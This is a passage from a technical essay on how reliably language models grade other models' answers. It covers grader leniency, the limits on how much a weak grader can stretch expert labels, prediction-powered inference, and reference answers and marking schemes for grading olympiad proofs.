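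The clearest evidence is that graders are too lenient. All eleven graders that Lin and colleagues tested passed more answers than were correct, by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B passed 40% of the wrong answers to questions it could answer and 69% of the wrong answers to questions it couldn't. It also passed 74% of the right answers to questions it had got wrong. It would have failed nearly all of them if it had been strictly comparing each answer with its own.

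Graders can be lenient even when they have the correct answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave thirteen model graders short trivia answers along with reference answers. They modeled each grader as giving the true verdict with some probability and otherwise passing the answer with a second probability, which they called its leniency bias. These probabilities were 0.87 and 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, so it would pass 9% of wrong answers (0.13 × 0.69) and fail 4% of right ones (0.13 × 0.31). It rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as "Edward" for Edward VI.

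Current models vary widely in how lenient their grading mistakes are. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's mistakes were lenient, compared with 72% for GPT-5.5 and 39% for gpt-oss 120b, an open model from OpenAI. Someone who needs a strict grader can therefore look for one among existing models.

Confident prose probably contributes to graders passing wrong answers. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that model graders favor answers that are longer, well formatted and free of expressions of doubt. JEV fell 13.5 points behind GPT-6 Astra on pairs in which the wrong answer was written more elaborately. In the Polish exam, the human examiners warned that one model's text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". None of this measures how often style decides the verdict on a question the grader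 can't solve.

Evidence also suggests that graders rely only partly on their own answers. When Lin and colleagues gave each grader its own earlier answer as the reference, the partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 exceeded 0.5. So under ordinary prompting, the graders can't have been comparing answers with their own very consistently. On MMLU-Pro, supplying the grader's own answer improved grading by models that could answer more than about half the questions and worsened grading by the others.

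Lin and colleagues recommend the method when no better reference is available, because a user can then choose a grader by how well it answers. But the method also ties each verdict to the grader's own solution, which brings premise 2 closer to true. On a frontier task, that solution will usually be wrong. On the finance questions GPT-4o had failed, its kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16 when it saw its own answer.

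Shared misconceptions are harder to demonstrate. A grader that passes its own wrong answers too readily may be repeating its mistake, or it may favor its own style. In a more informative test, Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model's score as a grader fell from 64% on GPT-4o's pairs to 45% on its own, while GPT-4o's score fell only from 57% to 54%. Claude had written both answers in each new pair, so preferring its own style wouldn't lead it to favor the wrong one. But the team had picked questions on which Claude was unreliable, and it may not have known the answers. A direct test would compare how often a grader passes a wrong answer identical to its own with how often it passes a different wrong answer to the same question.

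A developer can measure a grader's leniency on questions with known solutions, then adjust the prompt or choose a stricter model. These changes may do little about a misconception that the grader shares with the candidate. Neither model has a basis for detecting the mistake, and running the same grader again will tend to produce the same verdict.

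## What a grader no better than the candidate can measure

A developer comparing two candidates needs only their average scores, and a grader's errors might cancel out over several hundred answers. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out when the errors don't cancel and how well a small number of expert labels can correct for them. Their main result is that if the grader is no more accurate than the candidate, its verdicts can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, however many verdicts there are.

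### How a grader can reverse a ranking

The analysis needs only three numbers. The candidate's true score, b, is the share of its answers that are right. The grader passes a share p of the right answers and fails a share q of the wrong ones. Two familiar quantities follow from these:

agreement = bp + (1 − b)q

bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

Grader bias is the average grade minus the candidate's true score. It rises when wrong answers pass and falls when right answers fail.

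A grader that added 5 points to every candidate's score would still rank them correctly, but the ranking can be wrong when the bias differs between candidates. Suppose a grader marks 100 yes/no questions using its own answers as the key, and only 80 of those answers are right. Three candidates answer those 80 questions correctly, along with some of the other 20. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so when a candidate and the grader are both wrong, their answers match and the candidate gains a point it shouldn't have. The candidate loses a point wherever it is right and the grader is wrong.

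| Candidate's true score | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Score from the grader | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 15 | 5 | 95 | +10 |
| 95 | 5 | 15 | 85 | −10 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 | −20 |

The ranking is exactly backward, and a copy of the grader would score 100. Dorner and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the questions have two possible answers and every candidate correctly answers all the questions the grader gets right. Adding more questions of the same kind only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

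Real candidates sometimes miss questions the grader gets right, and most questions have more than two possible answers. To see what happens under these conditions, the team took MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and used as the key the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right. Grading with this key badly scrambled the order of the ten best models of mid-2024 but didn't fully reverse it.

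Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern across 71 models. Each grader tended to overrate candidates weaker than itself and underrate stronger ones. Shared mistakes explain the overrating. When two models both got a four-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger between models from the same company and between more accurate models, which is a problem for developers who would like to use the most accurate models to grade each other.

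In these tests the grader only supplied an answer key. A grader that reads the candidate's work may behave differently, since Lin and colleagues found that graders don't consistently compare answers with their own. We therefore expect a milder effect in that case. But even on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 read the replies, its verdicts didn't always preserve the order of the best models.

Grader errors unrelated to the candidate are much less harmful. If the grader in the yes/no example were right on a random 60 of the 100 questions, the candidate at 85 would score 57 on average and the candidate at 95 would score 59. The order is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, so detecting it takes many more questions. Dorner and colleagues simulated a grader like this on MMLU and got nearly perfect rankings.

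Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*. If p and q are the same for every candidate, and the grader is more likely to pass right work than wrong work, its scores will rank the candidates correctly given enough answers, without any expert labels.

The result holds only for right/wrong grades. Suppose answers can earn 0, 1 or 2 points, and the grader gives two candidates these grades on 100 answers each:

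| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Total if the grader is accurate | Total if it gives 1 point to half the answers that deserve 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 10 | 80 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Candidate B | 35 | 35 | 30 | 95 | 125 |

Candidate A is better if the grader is accurate, and candidate B is better if the grader gives full marks too rarely. The grader treats both candidates alike in either case, but we can't tell from the grades alone which case is true.

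A developer also can't tell from right/wrong grades alone whether p and q are the same for every candidate. If the developer knows only that the grader agrees with experts on 90% of each candidate's answers, the grader could still reverse any true gap smaller than 20 points. Its 10 errors per 100 answers might all be wrong answers passed for the weaker candidate and right answers failed for the stronger one, which would overrate the first by 10 points and underrate the second by 10. In general, an agreement rate of r guarantees the correct order only for candidates whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r).

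The best models often differ by only a point or two, and separating them on this basis would require an agreement rate above 99% for each. This is the worst case, and a grader's biases toward two similar candidates will usually be similar. But in the yes/no example, the reversal occurred even though all three candidates had the same agreement rate of 80%.

### Correcting the grader with expert labels

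An obvious remedy is to measure the grader's bias on each candidate and subtract it. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for doing this with a small random sample of expert labels.

Suppose a candidate has written 10,000 proofs and the grader passes 70% of them. Experts then label 100 of the proofs, chosen at random, and pass 60. The grader passed 68 of the same 100. It appears to be 8 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 8 = 62%.

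We can also start from the experts' figure of 60%. The grader passed 68% of the sample but 70% of all the proofs, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average, so we raise the estimate by 2 points, to 62%. Here the grader is used to check whether the experts' sample happened to be unusually good or bad.

The corrected estimate is right on average no matter how biased the grader is, but it isn't always more precise than the experts' figure alone. If the grader's verdicts correlate only weakly with the experts', the 2-point adjustment is mostly noise. Users can reduce the adjustment to limit this noise. Halving it would give 61%. With the best possible fraction of the adjustment, the estimate is never less precise than the experts' figure alone.

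In practice, a weak grader can still make an estimate worse. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) used the small model Qwen2.5 7B to help estimate average human ratings on two tasks. The model's unadjusted judgements raised the effective number of human labels by 2% on one task and reduced it by 40% on the other.

Dorner and colleagues call this change the sample efficiency factor. A factor of 1.5 means that 100 expert labels become as informative as 150. For right/wrong grades they prove that

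factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts' verdicts on this candidate's answers. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of at most 1.33, and 0.9 gives at most 5.3. The bound covers every unbiased method that labels a random sample and uses nothing but the verdicts, so a cleverer formula won't beat it. Nor will more verdicts from the same grader, because the estimate of its bias still depends on the experts' sample.

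A team can use this relationship to decide how many expert labels to buy. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for the number, based on how well the grader predicts human scores in a pilot study. If the pilot is too small or unrepresentative and makes the grader look better than it is, the team will buy too few labels.

### Why expert labels at most double in value

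By the main theorem, if a grader's agreement rate is at least 0.5 but no higher than the candidate's true score b, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2. On yes/no questions, the agreement rate is the grader's accuracy, so the condition means that the grader is no better at the questions than the candidate.

Such a grader helps little. For example, if the candidate answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the grader agrees with the experts on 90 of the 100 answers, there are only 10 wrong answers to find and the grader makes 10 mistakes, so its value depends on which answers it misjudges.

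| The grader's 10 mistakes | Answers passed | Bias | ρ² | Highest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are right answers failed | 80 | −10 points | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| Five of each kind | 90 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| All are wrong answers passed | 100 | +10 points | 0 | 1 |

In the best case, the grader fails 10 right answers. It then fails 20 answers in total, including all 10 wrong ones. More generally, if the candidate's score and the agreement rate both equal x, the factor is at most 2x, so it approaches 2 only when both are close to perfect.

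The grader that makes five mistakes of each kind gives this candidate exactly the right score, but it is less useful than the one that is 10 points too harsh. Nobody knows its bias is zero until experts have checked, and its verdicts do little to make that check more precise. The last grader passes every answer, so its verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct.

Estimating this candidate's score with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes 900 expert labels. The harsh grader could reduce that to 500 and the unbiased one to about 720. These savings can be worthwhile because expert labels on hard tasks are expensive, but experts still have to label hundreds of answers.

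The limit is even lower for the candidates in the reversed ranking, which correctly answered every question the grader did. Dorner and colleagues prove that the factor for such candidates is at most 1.125 on yes/no questions. When the grader scores 80 and the candidate 85, the factor is about 1.01.

The theorem requires a candidate that succeeds at least half the time, and a candidate may usually fail frontier tasks. But the proof works equally well if we swap right and wrong. If a candidate fails 90% of the tasks, a grader that marks every answer wrong without reading it agrees with experts 90% of the time. Any grader that agrees with them no more often than that also has a factor of at most 2.

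The theorem sets only a weak limit when the candidate succeeds about half the time. A grader with 90% agreement and equal numbers of each kind of mistake could then have a factor of 2.8. But a grader has to be good to reach 90% on tasks like these, and premise 2 raises the question of whether it can do so without being able to solve them. Dorner and colleagues assume that grading and solving are about equally difficult and work out what follows, without trying to answer that question.

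### Tests on real models

The team calculated an upper bound on the factor from real models' answers. On MMLU, with one model's answers as the key for another's, the bound was below 2, and often far below, except when the leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama 3 70B.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 compared replies from six models, with the majority vote of experts as ground truth. The bound approached 2 for some candidates but never reached it. The same was true on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, even when the strongest model in the test graded the weakest.

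Letting the grader express uncertainty helped a little. Llama 3.1 405B gave the probability that each MMLU answer was right, instead of marking it right or wrong. This raised the factor for every candidate, but it stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 and only slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B. The team also proved a version of the theorem for such graders, but it covers only prediction-powered inference, not every unbiased method.

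These models are all old, and current ones would do far better on the same questions. That doesn't affect the theorem, which makes no assumptions about how a grader works. But these tests don't show how often today's graders fall short of today's candidates.

### Agreement is a poor guide to a grader's value

All three graders in the last table agree with the experts 90% of the time, but one is nearly twice as useful as another. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for using the average of p and q instead. This average is 94% for the harsh grader, 72% for the unbiased one and 50% for the one that passes everything, which ranks them correctly by usefulness.

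Another option is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. For right/wrong verdicts from a grader with no bias, kappa equals ρ, so it directly gives a limit on the factor. Llama 3.3 70B's kappa of 0.28 on JudgeBench would limit the factor to 1.09, while Claude Opus 4.6's kappa of 0.88 would allow a factor of more than 4. Those kappas come from choosing between pairs of answers, so these limits are rough, but they show how much the gains depend on a very good grader.

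Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with kappa for their 21 graders. On MT-Bench, agreement ranged from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51, an average gap of 39 percentage points. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench, which consists of pairs of chosen and rejected replies.

The MT-Bench figure probably exaggerates the role of chance. The agreement rate leaves out comparisons that the human experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. The audit puts chance agreement at about one third because graders can give three verdicts. With chance agreement at that level, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, but its reported kappa is 0.51. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from how the graders handled ties.

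The audit gives better evidence against relying on one benchmark. Eleven of the 21 graders changed rank by four or more places between benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a grader on at least two benchmarks, one labeled for human preference and one labeled for correctness. They switched off or limited extended reasoning in the models that use it, so some of these graders may do better in normal use.

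### Ways round the limit

Dorner and colleagues name several ways to gain more than a factor of 2. The most important is to find tasks where checking is easier than solving, so that the grader makes fewer mistakes than the candidate. If it makes half as many, the bound rises from 2 to 4, and if it makes a tenth as many, the bound rises to 20. These are again upper limits, and the actual factor can be lower. For example, if the candidate gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and the grader's only mistake is to fail one right answer, the bound is 20 but the factor is at most 9.9.

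A developer might also train a specialized grader if the task has plenty of labeled examples. This could work well for a routine task with years of records, but it is harder for a frontier task, where labels are scarce.

The theorem applies to any imperfect grader, including cheap human ones. If the majority vote of crowdworkers is less accurate than the candidate, their labels can at most double the value of expert labels.

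#### Choosing which answers the experts label

The theorem assumes that experts label a random sample, so choosing the sample in a better way might beat its bound. Dorner and colleagues calculated the bound separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, since a grader that is weaker overall could still be stronger in some subjects. The bound stayed below 2 in every subject when GPT-4 graded two stronger models. When those models graded GPT-4, the bound exceeded 2 in six subjects for one model and in one subject for the other.

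Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted answers by the grader's score, divided them into ten groups, and had humans label a fixed share of each group. This keeps the sample from containing too many answers with high or low scores. Without the grouping, the mean squared error was 1.1 to 1.6 times as high on three sets of human preferences, and about 1.5 to 3 times as high for 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence.

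The larger gains came on a task where the grader only had to check whether the cited evidence supported the answer, which is presumably easier than finding the answer and the evidence. Once the answers were grouped, also correcting the estimate reduced the error by at most about 5%, even with the best possible weights. Grouping and correction mostly use the same information, so a team that does one gains little from adding the other.

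Collecting more labels where the grader's confidence was low had mixed results in the same study. It halved the squared error for one system but raised it by 72% for another. The grader's confidence in the second system's highest-scoring answers was close to 100%, so the rule cut the number of labels for that group from 25 to 5, but 23% of those answers were wrong. A grader that passes bad work with high confidence would cause this problem repeatedly, and the graders in earlier experiments often erred in that direction.

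#### Putting bounds on the grader's error rates

Another approach is to risk a small bias in order to keep the estimate from varying widely when there are few expert labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) first use the expert labels to estimate a plausible range for each of the grader's two error rates. They then look for the true score and error rates that best explain all the labels and verdicts together, while keeping the error rates inside those ranges.

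On toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as prediction-powered inference. Also grouping answers by the grader's confidence raised the largest reduction to about 30%. The gains were largest when expert labels were scarcest. These improvements are useful but small relative to the problem.

The same paper shows what would change it. If the grader's error rates were known exactly, the factor would be

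1 + (N/n)ρ²

where n is the number of expert labels and N is the number of additional answers that only the grader has judged. This has no upper limit, because N can grow indefinitely. Take the unbiased grader from the earlier example, with ρ² = 0.20. With 100 expert labels and 10,000 additional verdicts, its factor would be about 21 instead of 1.25. So a mediocre grader could measure an average score very precisely if someone knew how often it made each kind of mistake on this candidate's work. What holds it back is the circle of validation more than its lack of ability.

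A developer who reuses error rates measured on older candidates can misjudge a new one. Suppose the grader passed 95% of the older candidates' right proofs and 20% of their wrong ones. It still passes 95% of a new candidate's right proofs, but it passes 50% of the wrong ones because they are more convincing. If 60% of the new candidate's proofs are right, the grader passes 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77% of the candidate's proofs. A developer who assumes the old error rates will conclude that 76% of the proofs are right, since 0.76 × 95% + 0.24 × 20% = 77%. This estimate is 16 points too high, and another million verdicts would make the developer more confident in it without correcting it. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of grader and candidate separately against true answers, which means collecting new labels for every new candidate.

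## Giving the grader a correct answer or a marking scheme

Calibration measures a grader's mistakes without changing the grader. A developer can also try to prevent those mistakes by showing the grader a correct answer. In the finance experiment, this greatly improved grading on questions the graders had failed.

A grader with a reference answer only has to judge whether the candidate's answer is equivalent to it, without working out the correct answer itself. When the answers are short, good models almost never get this wrong. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 400 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the final answer in each solution and compare it with the correct one. The model has to recognize, for example, that "all real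 numbers except −4" describes the same set as a reference written as two intervals.

This grader disagreed with human graders on 9 of 800 solutions. It passed 1 of the 275 they had failed and failed 8 of the 525 they had passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve only 68% of the problems itself. So premise 2, that grading takes about as much ability as doing the task, is false when the grader has the correct answer and only the answer matters.

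Somebody still has to produce the reference, but only once per problem, because it can be reused to grade every later answer. References are therefore well suited to problems that people have solved and models haven't.

A correct final answer can come from bad reasoning. One problem asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried functions of the form ax + b, found g(x) = 5x and declared it the only solution. That is correct, but o3 had ruled out only other straight lines. A grader that compares final answers would pass this solution, while an olympiad examiner would give it few points or none.

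### Grading whole proofs

A reference solution helps the grader less when the candidate's work is a proof, because correct proofs can differ so much. A marking scheme gives the grader more guidance.

Luong and colleagues built ProofAutoGrader, which gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the candidate's proof, a correct proof as a reference and grading guidelines specific to that problem. They instruct the model to assume that the reference is correct, but describe it as only one valid approach. Olympiad examiners grade from 0 to 7, and ProofAutoGrader uses four of those grades: 7 for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for partial progress and 0 for the rest.

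Experts graded 840 proofs from 14 models, each of which attempted 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. ProofAutoGrader's average grade for each model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems that the team built while preparing for the 2025 IMO, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

These figures are weak evidence about the accuracy of any single grade. Each model's average covers 30 problems, so many errors cancel out. Expert scores for the 14 models also ranged from 12% to 89% on the basic problems and from 3% to 66% on the advanced ones, so even a rough grader would get most of the order right. And a correlation doesn't fall if the grader is equally too generous to every model, and Luong and colleagues report that ProofAutoGrader tends to grade too high.

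They recommend that people check individual grades, and two of ProofAutoGrader's mistakes show why. One proof showed that a sum was at least as large as each of two quantities, then wrongly concluded that the first quantity was at least as large as the second. For example, 10 is larger than both 3 and 7, but 3 is not larger than 7. ProofAutoGrader missed the error. Another proof took an unexpected route and relied on a lemma that left out a necessary condition. The human examiner saw that adding the condition repaired the proof and gave it 6 points, but ProofAutoGrader marked the whole solution wrong.

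The team also had models grade 1,000 proofs with no reference or guidelines. The models sorted the proofs into four categories of roughly equal size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model, o3, was right 54% of the time. We can't attribute the whole difference from ProofAutoGrader to the missing reference, though, because this test scored individual grades and the correlations used averages.

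### What each addition gains

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, separated the two effects by changing only what the grader saw. They took 145 problems from six competitions, had three models write 435 proofs, and had experts grade each proof from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from human solutions. One scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later steps, and caps the score at 5 if the final lemma is flawed. The experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable.

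The table gives each grader's average error in points, compared with the experts' grades.

| Grader | No extra material | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

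The marking scheme helped every grader more than the reference did, and only o3 did better with both than with the scheme alone. Taking the median of five o3 runs lowered its error slightly further, to 0.93. With both the scheme and the reference, o3 came within one point of the experts' grade on 76.5% of proofs, compared with 49.5% with neither. Two experts who graded the same proof were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

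Without a correct answer or a marking scheme, o3's main error was overrating bad proofs. It gave those that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. Even with both, Gemini 2.5 Pro still favored its own proofs. On average, it graded them 1.4 points too high, while its grades for o3's proofs were almost exactly right.

Ma and colleagues then used o3 to choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. When o3 could only label a proof correct or incorrect, the proofs it chose averaged 2.48 points. Using the median of five runs with the reference and marking scheme raised the average to 4.14, close to the 4.62 possible if it had always chosen the best proof.

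*RefGrader* tested a more elaborate procedure, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, first collected human solutions from an online forum. The model then grades a proof in five steps:

1. It sorts the human solutions into groups by approach.
2. It picks the group most like the candidate's proof.
3. It breaks a reference solution from that group into its main ideas.
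4. It divides 7 points among them.
5. It grades the proof against the resulting scheme.

The team tried four versions of this procedure on two sets of model-written proofs. One set came from MathArena, a website that publishes expert grades for models' solutions to recent competitions. The other contained proofs for problems from the IMO Shortlist, a list of problems proposed for the olympiad.

| What the grader had | Average error, MathArena | Average error, IMO Shortlist |
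|---|---|---|
| No reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Reference only | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Reference and model-written scheme | 1.26 to 1.50 | 1.19 to 1.36 |

Someone who gave every proof the same typical grade without reading it would be off by about 1.87 points on MathArena and 1.68 on the Shortlist. Without a reference, the grader's error was larger than this. It could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones fairly well, but it graded partial credit poorly because it almost never gave less than 3 points. Averaging several runs of this grader didn't consistently improve its grades, so the marking scheme's advantage doesn't come from the extra computation.

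Premise 2 looks too weak for partial credit, for a reason Mahdavi and colleagues suggest. A model that can solve a problem by one method may be unable to finish the method the candidate chose, and then it can't tell how close the candidate came. Grading an unfinished proof may therefore take more ability than solving the problem.

Part of the benefit of a marking scheme, though, is that it shows how many points examiners give for a particular step, which the grader couldn't deduce from the mathematics. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the experts had used the same schemes as the graders, and o3 became less accurate when it worked from a different one. But this can't explain all of the benefit, because adding RefGrader's schemes to the reference cut the error on MathArena by 34% to 44%, even though the examiners there had not used those schemes.

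### Errors planted in correct proofs

A more demanding test uses wrong proofs that closely resemble right ones. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each new proof, they picked a target grade at random and planted errors that should bring the proof down to that grade. The most common errors were gaps in the logic and misapplied theorems. Two experts graded the resulting 48 proofs.

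The team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Grading a 7-point proof as 1 therefore counts 36 times as much as grading it as 6. The two experts had a weighted kappa of 0.76 with each other. With the reference and marking scheme, every model stayed below 0.70, which some specialists in automated scoring treat as the minimum for educational use. Without the reference and marking scheme, the best model reached 0.53.

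The extra material raised the models' weighted kappa by only 0.06 on average, and it made some of them worse. These are average results for single attempts:

| Grader | Without reference and scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.45 | 0.29 |

Ospanov and colleagues found that the smaller models that got worse often failed to follow the reference and made things up. The design of the test probably contributed too. Each flawed proof was an altered copy of the reference, so a grader that compares the two will see that they nearly match. Claude Sonnet 4.6's grades fit this explanation. They averaged 1.2 to 1.3 points too high with the reference and scheme, and 0.4 to 0.6 points too low without either.

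If this is right, a reference helps least with the wrong proofs that look most like correct ones, and a strong candidate may write more of these than a weak one. But 48 proofs of six problems is a small sample, and the graders didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

Some graders can grade better with the same material. The team had a model argue for each grade from 0 to 7, then spend 16 rounds judging how fair the arguments were, returning most often to the grades that looked best. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa from 0.46, which it got with a majority vote of 16 ordinary attempts, to 0.63. DeepSeek V4 Flash's kappa was 0.66 with both methods.

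### When the grader and the reference disagree

A reference is useful only if the grader follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* tests this with thirteen graders and four sets of factual questions. The researchers replaced each correct reference with a wrong one and checked whether the graders still judged answers by the reference they were given.

GPT-4o often didn't follow the reference answer when it was wrong. On a set of science questions, its grading accuracy was 98.5% with the original references. Accuracy fell to 49.8%, no better than chance, when the researchers substituted random answers of the same type, such as one person's name for another's, and to 77.1% when the wrong references were more plausible. Most of the graders' mistakes came from rejecting answers that matched the new reference.

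GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four sets. Reasoning seems to help, since Qwen 3 30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3% on the science questions while its reasoning version fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. Model size alone didn't help. Changing the prompt helped only partly at best. Stronger instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.

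The graders overrode the reference because it conflicted with what they had learned in training. The loss almost disappeared when the wrong reference matched a grader's own wrong answer. It was also smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a model is likely to have weaker beliefs. A grader may have no firm belief about the answer to a frontier task, so it might follow the reference more readily. The risk of a grader overriding a correct reference is greatest when the reference contradicts a common misconception.

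A grader that always follows the reference has the opposite weakness, because it also follows the reference's mistakes. Such mistakes are common in hard material, as the corrections to FrontierMath showed. Like errors in a key the grader wrote itself, they lower the score of a correct candidate and raise the score of one that makes the same mistakes. It may be safer to tell the grader to follow the reference but report any disagreement, so that a person can check the reference.

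### Correct solutions by another route

A correct reference can also mislead a grader if the candidate solves the problem differently. ProofAutoGrader's prompt generally rules out partial credit for results that its guidelines don't mention, so a candidate who has made real progress with a different approach can be graded too low.

Ma and colleagues compared a flexible instruction, which lets the grader give equivalent credit for other valid approaches, with a strict one, which tells it to penalize departures from the scheme. The average error of o3 was lower with the flexible instruction (0.96 points) than with the strict one (1.10). Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better with the strict instruction, probably because it stopped them from giving too much credit. Developers who use weaker graders may therefore have to choose between accuracy on ordinary proofs and fairness to unusual ones.

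This rarely matters in olympiads. Luong and colleagues note that a scheme usually covers the one or two most common approaches and that few solutions fall completely outside it. Thousands of students attempt similar problems, so examiners know what to expect. But a new research problem may have only one known solution, and a strong candidate could easily find another. RefGrader's method of matching each proof to the most similar human solution doesn't help much when there is only one to choose from.

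### Rubrics outside mathematics

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organization RAND, tested marking schemes on other kinds of work: school essays, answers to specialist biology questions, records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier, and models' responses to harmful requests. Experts or trained annotators had graded all of them.

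The simplest of the five methods gives the grader the original rubric in a single prompt. In the other four, a model rewrites the rubric, the grader checks each listed item separately, a model splits the rubric into weighted criteria, or a program searches for a better prompt. The table gives GPT-4.1's average error as a percentage of the grading scale. RAND didn't try every method on every task.

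| Method | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric, one prompt | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 |
| Each item checked separately | – | 14.4 | 8.6 | – |
| Rubric split into weighted criteria | 13.6 | – | – | 23.5 |
| Automatically optimized prompt | 20.2 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 |

The original rubric was the best choice or very close to it on every task. Checking items separately helped some smaller models grade the biology answers, for example by cutting Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26% to 16%. On the essays, GPT-4.1 with the original rubric was slightly more accurate than three administrative assistants, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

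RAND's main finding is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders, but those graders were weaker models that also had the rubric. The reduction therefore shows the value of a better model rather than the value of a rubric. The comparison between methods suggests that a model seldom improves a rubric that experts have already written. Dev and colleagues suspect that the automatic optimization failed because it tuned the prompt to model-written practice examples that didn't resemble the real ones closely enough. They tested only older models without extended reasoning, and newer ones may be better at revising rubrics.

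RefGrader's model-written marking schemes worked much better, but the model wrote them from correct human solutions, and there was no expert scheme for them to replace.

### Tasks nobody has solved

The mathematical studies all relied on solutions that people already had. Unsolved problems, such as those in Epoch AI's Erdős collection when it appeared, have no reference solution to give the grader. Ospanov and colleagues call writing a good marking scheme without a reference an open problem, and their own grading method requires one.

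A model that writes the missing reference itself will usually get it wrong, which can make the grading worse, as in the finance experiment. Writing a marking scheme takes a little less knowledge. A model may know that a proof has to cover negative numbers, or that it mustn't assume its conclusion, without knowing how to prove the theorem. A grader can use requirements like these to reject some bad proofs, but not to judge which intermediate results are true or how far an incomplete proof has got. Marking schemes helped most with those judgments in the experiments.

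A more detailed scheme brings back the circle of competence, because writing it correctly can require knowledge the model lacks. Suppose a model writes a scheme for an unsolved problem and gives 3 of the 7 points for proving a lemma that is false. A candidate that makes the same mistake and offers a convincing proof gets the 3 points, while one that finds a counterexample gets none of them. The developer could have a second model check the scheme first, but that model would have to detect the error in the lemma.

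## Human experts as graders

A mathematician in the right field could catch a false lemma in a marking scheme, or skip the scheme and grade the candidate's proof directly. Relying on experts means rejecting premise 3, that no available grader is more able than the candidate. First Proof, which brought thirty mathematicians together in October 2026, is a serious attempt to use expert graders for research mathematics. It has run three batches of problems, and its organizers changed the grading each time.

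### The first batch had no referees

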